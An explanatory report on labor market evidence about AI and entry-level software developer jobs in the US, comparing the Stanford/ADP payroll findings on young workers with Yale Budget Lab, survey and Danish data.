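# AI and early-career software developer jobs: the labor market evidence

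## Developer hiring since 2020 and how AI exposure is measured

Since 2022, young people in the United States have found it much harder to get a first job as a software developer, and economists disagree about how much of this artificial intelligence has caused. Technology companies now use large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write a growing share of their code, and writing simple code was a large part of junior developers' work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed US occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. They describe the gap but do not claim that AI caused it.

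The cause of the fall in entry-level developer hiring is hard to establish because several possible causes occurred within about a year. A pandemic hiring boom ended, interest rates began to rise, a tax rule made developers more expensive to employ, technology companies started large layoffs, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. No data set records the junior developers whom companies decided not to hire, or why.

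### Boom and slump, 2020–2023

The usual measure of demand for developers is the number of job postings on Indeed, which publishes an index set to 100 on 1 February 2020. Postings of all kinds fell when the COVID-19 pandemic began and took about a year to recover. Developer postings then grew faster than the rest and peaked in late February 2022 at more than double their pre-pandemic level, according to *Was there a tech-hiring bubble?* on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. Gergely pointed out in *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?*, a February 2025 issue of a newsletter for software engineers, that only banking had a boom close to that size.

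The FRED Blog dates the peak in developer job postings to mid-February 2022. About a month later, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its interest rate, which reached around 5% by 2023. Higher rates affect developers because young technology companies depend on investors' money. Investors put large sums into start-ups while borrowing was cheap and safe assets paid almost nothing, but that funding fell steeply once rates rose.

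The tax change took effect in the same year. Until then, a US company could deduct the whole cost of developing software, most of it developers' pay, from its taxable income in the year it spent the money. For tax years from 2022 onward, Section 174 of the tax code required companies to spread the deduction for work done in the United States over five years. A company that took in $1 million and spent all of it on developers now owed tax on most of that million in the first year, even though it had no cash left. Gergely thinks the rule cost some American jobs but doesn't consider it the main cause of the slump, partly because he dates it to 2023, after postings had begun to fall. That argument is much weaker given that the rule applied from 2022. Gergely's other argument is stronger. Postings in Britain and France dropped in a similar way, although the rule applies only to the United States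 and companies with headquarters there.

Fortune (2022) reported that developer postings on Indeed had fallen nearly 30% between December 2021 and October 2022, the largest drop of any profession on the site. By then, Meta and Uber had announced hiring slowdowns, and Netflix had announced layoffs. According to the FRED Blog, layoffs in the information industry rose 65.5% between April and December 2022, compared with 26% for the whole economy. This government category includes software publishing, telecommunications and data hosting. In January 2023 Google announced 12,000 job cuts and Microsoft 10,000.

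When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, nearly half of the net fall in technology postings between the 2022 peak and July 2025 had already happened, according to *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025), by the job site Indeed's Hiring Lab. The report's count includes help-desk and mathematical jobs as well as developer jobs. Postings kept falling steeply through the first half of 2023, when few employers were making much use of the new tools yet.

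ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is also an imprecise starting date for AI in programming, because GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types, was on the market well before then. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve Board economists, still uses that month as its dividing line, on the grounds that most managers probably learned then what the technology might do for productivity. That is reasonable, but any difference between developers' jobs before and after that month may also reflect the rise in interest rates.

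The slump hurt job seekers far more than people already employed. Indeed Hiring Lab found that employment in computer and mathematical occupations dipped 2% in 2024 but was still 19% above its 2019 level, compared with 2.4% growth across the economy. By early 2025, job postings for software engineers were 49% below their early 2020 level, and those for Android, Java, iOS and web developers were down by more than 60%. A hiring freeze like this shrinks the youngest age group whatever its cause, because some 25-year-old developers turn 26 each year and, if companies hire few graduates, no one replaces them in that group, even if no one loses a job.

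### Coding agents and the market in late 2026

Early AI coding tools suggested lines of code or answered questions. A coding agent takes a task described in ordinary language, writes the code, runs it and corrects its errors. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in late February 2025. By October 2026, agents were involved in one in three pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on the code-hosting site GitHub, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier, according to GitHub figures in Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026).

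Developer job postings held steady and then rose as AI coding agents spread. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that postings in late January 2026 were roughly level with a year earlier and 31.8% below February 2020. By June 2026 they had risen almost 15% since Claude Code's launch, while postings of all kinds had fallen 7%, though Indeed Hiring Lab still put developer postings 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Timing alone is weak evidence that agents caused the recovery or that ChatGPT caused the earlier slump.

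Little of the recovery was in jobs for beginners. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title for 37%, with some overlap between the two. The recovery may also have ended. In November, Rachitsky (2026) judged in *State of the tech job market* that demand for engineers "has stalled", based on job openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. These companies are a different group from the US employers that advertise on Indeed, so his finding need not conflict with Indeed's data.

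Job postings are an imperfect measure of hiring. Gergely found 663 Microsoft jobs on Indeed when Microsoft was advertising more than 1,000 jobs with "software" in the listing. Postings also don't always lead to hires, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that generative AI may lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

Unemployment among computer science graduates reflects their experience more directly. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, an Associated Press analysis published in September, put the rate at about 7.1% for recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering combined, but give no survey year. *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate* (Ngo, 2026) reports similar rates from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, based on 2024 data for graduates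 aged 22 to 27. Unemployment was 7% in computer science and 7.8% in computer engineering, compared with 5.6% for recent graduates in all subjects. The New York Fed's rate for all recent graduates was about 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026. Its figures by subject come from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau, and trail the market by a year or more.

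These unemployment estimates are also imprecise. *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, calculates the margin of error for the 2023 edition of the same table. The unemployment rate for computer engineering was 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 11%, a range that includes rates consistent with both a booming job market and the depths of the Great Recession. That year, 90% of 22- to 27-year-olds with degrees in computer and information sciences had a job.

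The number of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering tripled over a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024, according to Hollingsworth and Forster. Unemployment among them could therefore have risen even if companies had kept hiring as many as before. Students have begun to react. By spring 2026, enrollment in computer and information science at four-year institutions had fallen 8.4%.

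### Measuring exposure to AI

To separate AI's effects from those of other events in 2022, most researchers compare occupations. If AI is reducing employment, occupations whose work it can do should fare worse than those where it can do little. The comparison requires an AI exposure score for each occupation, which estimates how much of the occupation's work current AI could do or is used for. A high score does not mean that a given employer uses AI. The two main measures both start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes roughly 1,000 occupations and their tasks.

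One measure rests on judgment. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) had people and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rate the tasks. A task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without loss of quality. Most labor market studies use the version that goes by the Greek letter β:

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

E1 is the share of an occupation's tasks for which the model alone would be enough, and E2 is the share for which someone would first have to build more software around the model. An occupation with 40% of its tasks in E1 and 40% in E2 would score 0.6. GPT-4's ratings largely matched those of the human raters. The weakness of the ratings is their age. Crane and Soto observe that GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so its ratings had little basis beyond the description of AI in its instructions. The ratings also predate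 coding agents.

The other measure, the Anthropic Economic Index, is based on how people use Claude. For each request in a sample of conversations, Claude picks the O*NET task that fits best, and Anthropic publishes each task's share of the total. In the first release, in February 2025, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for more than a third of requests but only 3.4% of the workforce, and nearly all of those requests concerned programming. The index also distinguishes automation, in which the user hands over the task, from use that complements the user's own work. It covers only one company's customers, and a study of ChatGPT that Crane and Soto cite classed only 4.2% of prompts as programming. The first release excluded business accounts and programs that call Claude automatically; later releases include the automated traffic. Because the index measures present use, it can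 miss occupations in which people will soon start using AI.

Crane and Soto compared the two measures. For each, they selected the most exposed occupations, covering up to about a fifth of US private employment, and counted the jobs that fell into both groups.

| Share of US private employment | High exposure by task ratings | Lower exposure by task ratings |
|---|---|---|
| High exposure by Claude use | 10.0% | 8.8% |
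| Lower exposure by Claude use | 9.9% | 71.2% |

The two top groups share only about half of their employment. Crane and Soto rightly call this troubling, because a researcher who changes measures replaces roughly half of the workers under study. But both measures place almost all coder employment in the top group, 99.5% using the task ratings and 98.2% using the Claude data. Coders here are people in occupations for which programming is an important skill, especially software developers, and they make up about 3.7% of US employment. Crane and Soto chose to study coders partly because of the Claude data, so the task ratings are the more independent confirmation of coders' high exposure.

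The choice of exposure measure hardly matters for a study of developers alone, because the measures all put practically every coder in the top group. But that leaves no unexposed coders for comparison, so researchers end up comparing developers with nurses or cooks. Anything else that hurt software companies after 2022 will then look like an effect of AI exposure. The scores also apply to whole occupations, so a 23-year-old developer and a 50-year-old one have the same score, which can't by itself explain a difference in how they fare.

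### Data on young developers

Each available data source is incomplete. Government employer records cover almost every payroll job and can show workers' ages, but they classify jobs by industry rather than occupation, so a developer at a bank is counted under banking. Industries in which at least a tenth of the staff are coders employ less than half of US coders. Household surveys, the ACS and the monthly Current Population Survey (CPS), represent the whole population and include people without work, but they reach so few young developers that sampling error can hide a real change. Online résumés show the individual careers of millions of people, including first jobs and promotions, but those people choose whether to post a profile and when to update it. Payroll records show every month how many people of a given age hold a given job at a given firm, but they cover only firms that use the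 payroll company supplying the data, and they omit graduates who never found a job.

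## The Stanford payroll study: fewer young workers in exposed jobs

ADP runs payrolls for US firms that together employ more than 26 million people. It gains and loses clients all the time, which would change a count of everyone in its system even if no firm hired or fired anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore keep only firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The resulting ADP panel contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The November 2025 version of the study included 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month, while the Current Population Survey (CPS) reached about 50,000 employed people of all ages. A sample that large lets the researchers follow one age group in one occupation from month to month.

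ADP's researchers assign each of about 7,000 standardized job titles to an occupation. The Stanford researchers then rank the occupations by exposure, using the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, and divide them into quintiles. The quintiles contain similar numbers of occupations but very different numbers of workers. In November 2022 the most exposed quintile had 38.3% of the workers and the least exposed had 6.4%, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The most exposed quintile includes developers, accountants, receptionists, customer service representatives and chief executives. The least exposed includes janitors, construction laborers and home health aides.

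The panel is a fixed set of firms, so it leaves out every company founded after January 2021 and every company that has since closed. It also overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers. Employment in the panel grew 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice as fast as total US nonfarm employment. For developers, the missing start-ups matter most, because when a junior developer joins a new company instead of an old one, the data show a lost job. The authors get similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they caution that their data may still miss jobs that have moved to new, smaller businesses.

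### Young developers and older ones

According to MarketingProfs's summary of the study's first version, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% between its late 2022 peak and July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues again put the fall at nearly 20% with data to September 2025. The August 2026 revision and the Canaries Dashboard, which Stanford and ADP update monthly, show the developer series only as a chart. On the dashboard, the fall since ChatGPT's release was still about 20% in 2026. These figures are rounded and start from slightly different months, but they give no sign that the losses among young developers deepened much after mid-2025, when developer job postings were recovering.

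Older developers did better, with employment growing in every age group above 25 in the data to September 2025. By October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab was describing large declines at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among the rest. The declines may have spread partly because workers aged, since a company that hired few 23-year-olds in 2023 will have few 26-year-olds on its payroll in 2026.

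Customer service representatives show much the same pattern as software developers: employment fell clearly in the two youngest age groups and grew in the older ones. The researchers compare the two jobs because they have little in common apart from high AI exposure. Among home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal, employment has grown fastest for the youngest workers. Among stock clerks, who are also less exposed to AI, there is little relationship between age and employment.

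### How the 19% is calculated

The study's headline number covers all exposed occupations, not developers alone. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew about 10% in the other three. The kept-pace gap is how far employment in the exposed jobs stands below where it would be had it grown like employment of the same age group elsewhere:

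gap = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

Suppose 1,000 young people held exposed jobs in November 2022 and 890 did in June 2026. If employment had grown 10%, as it did in less exposed jobs, there would have been 1,100. The shortfall is 210, or 19% of 1,100. If employment in less exposed jobs had not grown at all, the shortfall would be 11%. The 19% figure needs no statistical model, but it depends on the strong assumption that, without whatever caused the shortfall, employment of young accountants and developers would have grown as fast as that of young nurses, cooks and cleaners.

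Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%. The two most exposed quintiles held about 57% of the age group's jobs in 2022, and their decline reduced its total employment by roughly 6 percentage points, but growth in the other jobs offset about 4 of those points. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed quintile and 6% in the whole panel, and the study accordingly reports no widespread job displacement.

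Earlier versions of the study had headline figures of a 13% relative decline with data to July 2025, then 16% with data to September 2025. These aren't directly comparable with the latest 19% because they come from another method. In that method, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers in exposed jobs with young workers in the least exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month. This removes the effect of a company cutting young staff equally in all kinds of jobs. On the kept-pace measure, the gap widened from 15% in the July 2025 data to 19% in June 2026.

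The newest monthly figures are slightly better, but one month's improvement is too little to show that the trend has changed. *Canaries Dashboard*, a series of posts by ADP's chief economist, Richardson, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. In July the year-on-year fall was 3%, the 34th consecutive month of decline. Employment at that age in the least exposed jobs was flat in both months.

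### Hiring, automation and pay

A group of workers can shrink because fewer people join it or because more leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when someone appears on a firm's payroll who wasn't there the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from it, whether they quit or were dismissed. Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at all ages and exposure levels. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, whereas a wave of layoffs would have had the opposite effect. Hiring rates for the two groups diverged after 2022.

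That finding fits the hiring freeze visible in developer job postings and, as evidence about AI, has the same weakness. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later. A general hiring freeze, whatever its cause, would therefore shrink the 22-to-25 group more in exposed jobs than in jobs people start at 18. The Stanford study addresses this objection by showing a similar divergence among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a college degree. This answers a good part of the objection, although the younger sample is smaller and its numbers vary more. Hiring and separations also affect each other, because a firm that few people leave has fewer vacancies to fill.

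Brynjolfsson and colleagues then use the Anthropic Economic Index to examine whether it matters how people use AI. The index's automation category includes tasks handed over whole, as well as exchanges in which a user pastes in an error message, gets a fix and comes back with the next error. Asking for an explanation, or for a check on one's own work, counts as complementary use. The researchers relate each occupation's change in employment jointly to its automation share, its complementary share and its total Claude use.

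For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automation in their occupation. The gap was under 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 50. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but it was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. With newer usage data, released between September 2025 and April 2026, the gap for the youngest group is 8 points instead of 10.

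The Stanford study treats this age pattern as its most direct evidence on how AI might be reducing employment, and a general slump would not obviously produce it. But the usage data come from well after the decline began. They also describe only what Claude users do, and an employer may need just as many people after its staff start handing tasks to AI. According to Fortune (2026), Nela Richardson of ADP argues that the key variable is whether AI automates people's work or augments (complements) it, with more lasting job growth where it augments. Among young workers, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds no clear relationship between augmentation and employment, so the data support the distinction but not the claim about job growth.

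Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay trends by age or exposure, although lower demand for young workers might be expected to reduce their pay. Average pay can mislead, because when a firm stops hiring beginners, its remaining young staff have longer service and higher salaries. The researchers therefore also look at new hires separately, and find no obvious link between exposure and young people's starting pay. Employers may be slow to change salaries. The data also omit bonuses and equity, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed occupations, including software.

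Young developers are a partial exception. Their base pay grew somewhat faster than that of older developers after ChatGPT's release, though the difference narrowed toward the end of the period. The paper offers two possible explanations. Firms may have cut mainly lower-paid junior posts, which would raise average pay without anyone getting a raise, or the supply of young developers may have shrunk. The first looks more likely, since the number of computing graduates has grown over the past decade.

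### Textbook knowledge and experience

The Stanford study suggests that AI may hurt a 23-year-old developer and not a 45-year-old with the same exposure score because younger workers rely more on codified knowledge. This is knowledge that people can write down and teach from a book, such as the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge comes with practice, such as knowing which part of an old system will break when someone changes it, or what a client means by an unclear request. Language models learn from text, so they should be better at codified knowledge than at tacit knowledge. New graduates have a lot of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge yet.

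Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that AI may let one experienced worker supervise more work, which reduces the need for juniors. Firms may also find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. And an employer that pays to train a beginner loses that investment if the beginner moves to a competitor. This problem grows if the beginner's simple tasks no longer cover the cost of training.

The test of the main idea is crude. The researchers had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, score 7,514 job descriptions from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge and again for tacit knowledge. They averaged the scores by occupation and sorted the occupations into four groups, high or low on each scale. Employment grew more slowly for early-career workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and faster for older workers in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

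Both results are in the direction the theory predicts, but the scores describe whole occupations, so they don't show whether junior developers do more textbook work than senior ones, which is the core of the argument. The instructions to the model also listed programming and knowledge of computers as examples of codified knowledge, so software jobs were likely to score high. The result for young workers is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for how many people in each occupation have a degree, while the result for experienced workers remains significant. The mechanism is plausible, and economists have built models around it, but the payroll data add little support for the half about beginners.

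### Education as a rival cause or AI's own channel

Education also complicates the headline result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this by comparing the most and least exposed quintiles at the occupation level, then controlling for the share of workers with a college degree, which in effect compares occupations with similar shares of graduates. They run the test on the main panel and on a smaller panel of firms with records since January 2018. They prefer the smaller panel because it covers more of the period before ChatGPT.

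The table gives the difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 between the most and least exposed quintiles, for workers aged 22 to 25. Figures are in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Controls | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
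| Share of graduates, interest rates and remote work | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

In the longer-running panel, controlling for education halves the gap, from about 18 points to 9, and the remaining gap is significant only at the lenient 10% level. Adding the other controls narrows it only to 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. Chandar (2026) reports nearly the same pattern in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, a set of slides with data to April. Growth in the most exposed jobs was 19% slower without controls, 10% slower with the education control, and 9% slower with all the controls.

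The estimated 5.9-point gap in the main panel isn't statistically significant, but the true gap could still be large. The estimate is compatible with anything from a shortfall of about 21 points to an advantage of about 9. It is so imprecise because exposure and education are closely related. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates, so there is no low-exposure graduate job to compare with software development.

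Whether the study should control for the share of graduates depends on what that share measures. It may reflect a separate cause. For instance, the pandemic disrupted schooling, and employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. In that case, the control removes a distortion, and the smaller gap is the better estimate. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, a high share of graduates is partly another measure of exposure to AI, and the control removes some of the effect being studied. The study treats the two estimates as the ends of a range, 9 to 18 points, which is fair because the payroll data can't show which is right.

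The researchers also split the occupations by the share of workers with degrees. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, young employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed, so education can't be the whole explanation. Where more than 70% have degrees, young employment fell overall, and differences by exposure were muted. Most developers are graduates, so the second comparison is the relevant one for them, and it gives weaker support to the AI explanation. It leaves open whether young developers suffered from AI or from something that hit young graduates in general.

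### Data corrections and jobs outside software

For the August 2026 version, the authors improved the matching of ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores. About 30% of the records lacked a code, and the authors filled these in from the worker's earlier or later job titles where they could. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile was 12% below its November 2022 level with all the filled-in codes, and 8% below without any. The authors conclude that the filled-in codes do not drive their findings, which is true for the direction of the change but less so for its size.

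The firm-adjusted estimates changed more. The August 2025 estimate was a fall of 11.7 log points for young workers in the most exposed quintile (at this size, log points are close to percent). With the same method and firm restrictions, the new data give a fall of 5.3 log points, which is not statistically significant. A looser restriction, which admits more firms, gives a statistically significant fall of 6.8 log points. The estimated fall for the fourth quintile grew from 10.5 to 12.8 log points, but developers are in the fifth, the most exposed.

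The estimate roughly halved, a serious weakening, even though the new data cover eleven more months in which the unadjusted gap widened. The drop also suggests that much of that gap reflects differences between firms. Exposed young workers may be concentrated at companies that hired fewer young people for all kinds of jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, acknowledges that this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much AI is responsible and how far the results apply beyond the panel. The gap is indeed smaller in national surveys.

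The overall result does not depend on software. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues drop all computer occupations, the difference between the most and least exposed quintiles is 19.0 points instead of 19.3. When they drop technology firms, it is 16.6. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also reports that employment in the most exposed quintile has shrunk by 4.5% a year among women aged 22 to 25 and by 2.5% among men, even though men in that quintile are more concentrated in technical jobs. A slump confined to technology could not fully explain these results. However, the result without computer occupations can't explain what happened to developers, because it excludes them.

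ADP anonymizes the firms, so the researchers cannot check whether the employers that cut junior hiring are the ones that adopted AI, which is one reason it is hard to show that AI caused the decline. Other economists cannot inspect the individual records, though the Stanford team publishes results by occupation. As a rough substitute for adoption data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues group states by how much their residents use Claude, relative to the size of the labor force. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and it fell least in the states with the lightest use. By region, it fell about 21% in the West and 7% in the South. The West also has many of the technology companies that hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, so the geographic pattern is about as consistent with a technology slump as with an effect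 of AI.

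## The case for little disruption: the Yale Budget Lab and national data

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, examined whether AI is changing the whole labor market, which payroll records from one company's clients can't show. In October 2025 Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee published *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, which covers the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and finds no sign of a general upheaval. They explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, national data would show fewer people working in the occupations it can automate most easily.

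### How fast the mix of occupations is changing

The Yale team uses the Current Population Survey (CPS) to track each occupation's share of employment, and combines the changes in a dissimilarity index. The standard index of this kind is half the sum of the changes in all the shares, counting rises and falls alike as positive numbers:

D = ½ × Σ |share now − share at the start|

Suppose an economy has only two occupations, with 60% of workers as cashiers and 40% as developers. A few years later the shares are 57% and 43%. Each has changed by 3 percentage points, so the index is half the total of 6, or 3. To restore the original mix, 3% of workers would have to switch occupations.

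The mix of US occupations has changed slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did in similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. But the faster change began before ChatGPT, so AI is probably not the main cause. The shares of workers in occupations with high, medium and low AI exposure also stayed steady.

Gimbel and colleagues note that computers and the internet took decades to change workplaces fully, because companies had to make other investments and adapt how they worked. They see AI as closer to what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a "normal technology", one that spreads gradually, than to forecasts of a sudden takeoff. The historical comparison is reassuring about AI's first three years, but computers also started slowly, so it offers no such reassurance about the next twenty.

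Later data have not changed the Yale lab's conclusion. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) described an update from early in the year, which found that people from jobs highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed longer than before. An analysis dated October 14, reported in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), again found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. Coding agents had been on sale for more than a year and a half by then.

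Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* reports that a Yale Budget Lab analysis found no evidence that AI affected employment or wages. It also reports the analysis's caveat that a finding of no effect depends on separating AI's effects from other changes in the economy. For example, strong demand for workers exposed to AI could hide losses caused by AI.

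The occupational index also doesn't account for age. If a company hires 40-year-old developers instead of the same number of 23-year-olds, the mix of occupations stays the same. The Yale team acknowledges that its method could miss harm to a small group of workers. It says its results are consistent with evidence that AI may be adding to unemployment among early-career workers, and equally consistent with a weak job market hurting them.

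### Unemployment and recent graduates

Unemployment figures support the Yale lab's overall conclusion. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, divides workers into quintiles of AI exposure using a measure published in 2021. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed quintile and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. That pattern fits a general slowdown better than a wave of job losses caused by AI.

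However, Atkinson and Yamco point out in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* that the CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who waited tables in college and can't find work as a programmer counts as an unemployed waiter. Data on unemployment by occupation therefore miss many of the people most likely to suffer from a freeze in junior hiring.

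Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied recent graduates as a group, using Current Population Survey data for June, July and August 2026, when a new class was entering the job market. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but didn't meet the official definition of unemployment raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

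This is among the best evidence for little disruption, because it is recent and concerns the group supposedly most at risk. But it covers graduates in every subject, so a bad year for computer science graduates might not show in the total. Comparing summers is also better for detecting a sudden change than a slow decline that began in 2023. SIEPR puts unemployment among recent graduates in early 2026 at 1.6 percentage points above its level three years earlier.

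Graduates who can't find professional work may take other jobs, which keeps them out of the unemployment figures. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that young graduates are less likely now than in 2017 to work in jobs that don't require a degree. The institute concludes that AI exposure does not appear to be causing the weak job market for young graduates.

### Danish records and employers' reports

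All these American studies infer AI's effects from the kind of work people do. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked data on which workers in Denmark used AI to employment data for 11 highly exposed occupations. It found essentially no effect on wages or hours, even as AI use became common, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence*.

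Humlum and Vestergaard found no effects among intensive users, early adopters, workers who reported large benefits from AI, or workplaces that had invested heavily in it, even though effects should be easiest to find in these groups. The result also holds for early-career jobs, which directly challenges the idea that AI hurts beginners first. Workers who adopted AI changed tasks and sometimes occupations, but their hours and earnings showed no net change.

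The Danish study is stronger than a comparison of exposure scores because it measures AI use. It is less useful for the dispute about junior developers because hours and earnings mainly describe people who have jobs, while the Stanford payroll study finds that the damage comes from jobs that companies never fill. The Danish study also dates from 2025, which is too early to show much about the effects of coding agents.

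Employers also report few effects. In Census Bureau data cited by SIEPR, only 5% of firms said AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. Rogelberg cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that found employers blamed AI for 55,000 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of the total. Gimbel suspects that some of those claims are excuses for bad management. Layoff counts are a poor test of the Stanford finding, though, since that finding concerns hiring.

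### Cheaper software and demand for developers

Demand for software is another reason AI might not reduce the number of developers. If AI lets each developer produce more, software becomes cheaper and better, and customers buy more of it. The number of developers needed is the amount of software produced divided by the amount each developer produces. Suppose AI makes developers 50% more productive. If customers then want twice as much software, companies need a third more developers (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33). If they want only 20% more, companies need a fifth fewer (1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8).

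In the simplest case, developers' pay is the only cost of software, pay per developer stays constant, and prices fall as fast as costs. The number of developers then grows only if customers' total spending on software grows. Economists call demand elastic when a lower price raises total spending.

Bessen (2026) argues in a Boston University report, *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, that demand for software has been elastic for decades. Output per developer, adjusted for price changes, rose 150% between 2003 and 2025, while the number of developers also grew. Productivity growth accelerated from 3.9% a year before ChatGPT to 6.0% a year between 2022 and 2025, but software output has grown faster, by about 9.3% a year. The United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out.

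Bessen calls the productivity data only suggestive, since they cover just three years of AI use. They may also partly reflect the hiring freeze. A company that stops hiring beginners has a more experienced staff, which raises its output per developer even if AI contributes nothing.

Demand can also stop growing. In the 19th century, machines eliminated most of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, yet textile employment grew because people bought so much more cloth. By the mid-20th century people had enough cloth, and lower prices no longer created jobs. Bessen thinks software is still far from that point, because people must design new products and check that they work.

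This is a good argument against expecting mass unemployment among developers, and the total number of jobs supports it. It is a much weaker argument that early-career developers will find work, because companies can meet higher demand by hiring experienced developers. Senior roles made up most of the recent recovery in developer job postings.

### Why both findings can be true

A sharp fall in young people's employment can have almost no effect on national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP panel. About 57% of them were in the two most exposed quintiles in November 2022, where their employment then fell by about 11%. As a share of all jobs, the loss is at most:

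0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

In a workforce of 100,000, that is about 630 jobs lost in three and a half years. Compared with the growth of young people's employment in less exposed occupations, the shortfall is about 1,200 jobs, or 1.2% of the total. A 0.6% loss would move the Yale lab's occupational index by at most about 0.6 points, and even that change could disappear if companies hired older people in the same occupations.

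Researchers on both sides accept this. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) judged that AI's overall effect on employment was probably small, and cited the Yale report and three other CPS studies in support. Researchers have yet to settle whether the gap among young workers is as large at other employers as it is in the ADP panel.

### The gap outside the ADP panel

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the most direct check by repeating their comparison with the American Community Survey (ACS). The table shows young workers' employment growth in the most exposed quintile minus that in the least exposed quintile between 2022 and 2024, in percentage points, with confidence intervals in parentheses. This measure differs from the 19% kept-pace gap.

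| Sector | ADP panel | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −2.2 (−5.5 to +1.1) |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 (+10.4 to +38.6) |

Across all sectors, the ACS gap is a sixth the size of the ADP gap and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Limiting the ACS sample to full-time civilian employees, the kind of workers in the ADP panel, hardly changes the gap. The ACS therefore doesn't support applying the ADP estimate to all young Americans.

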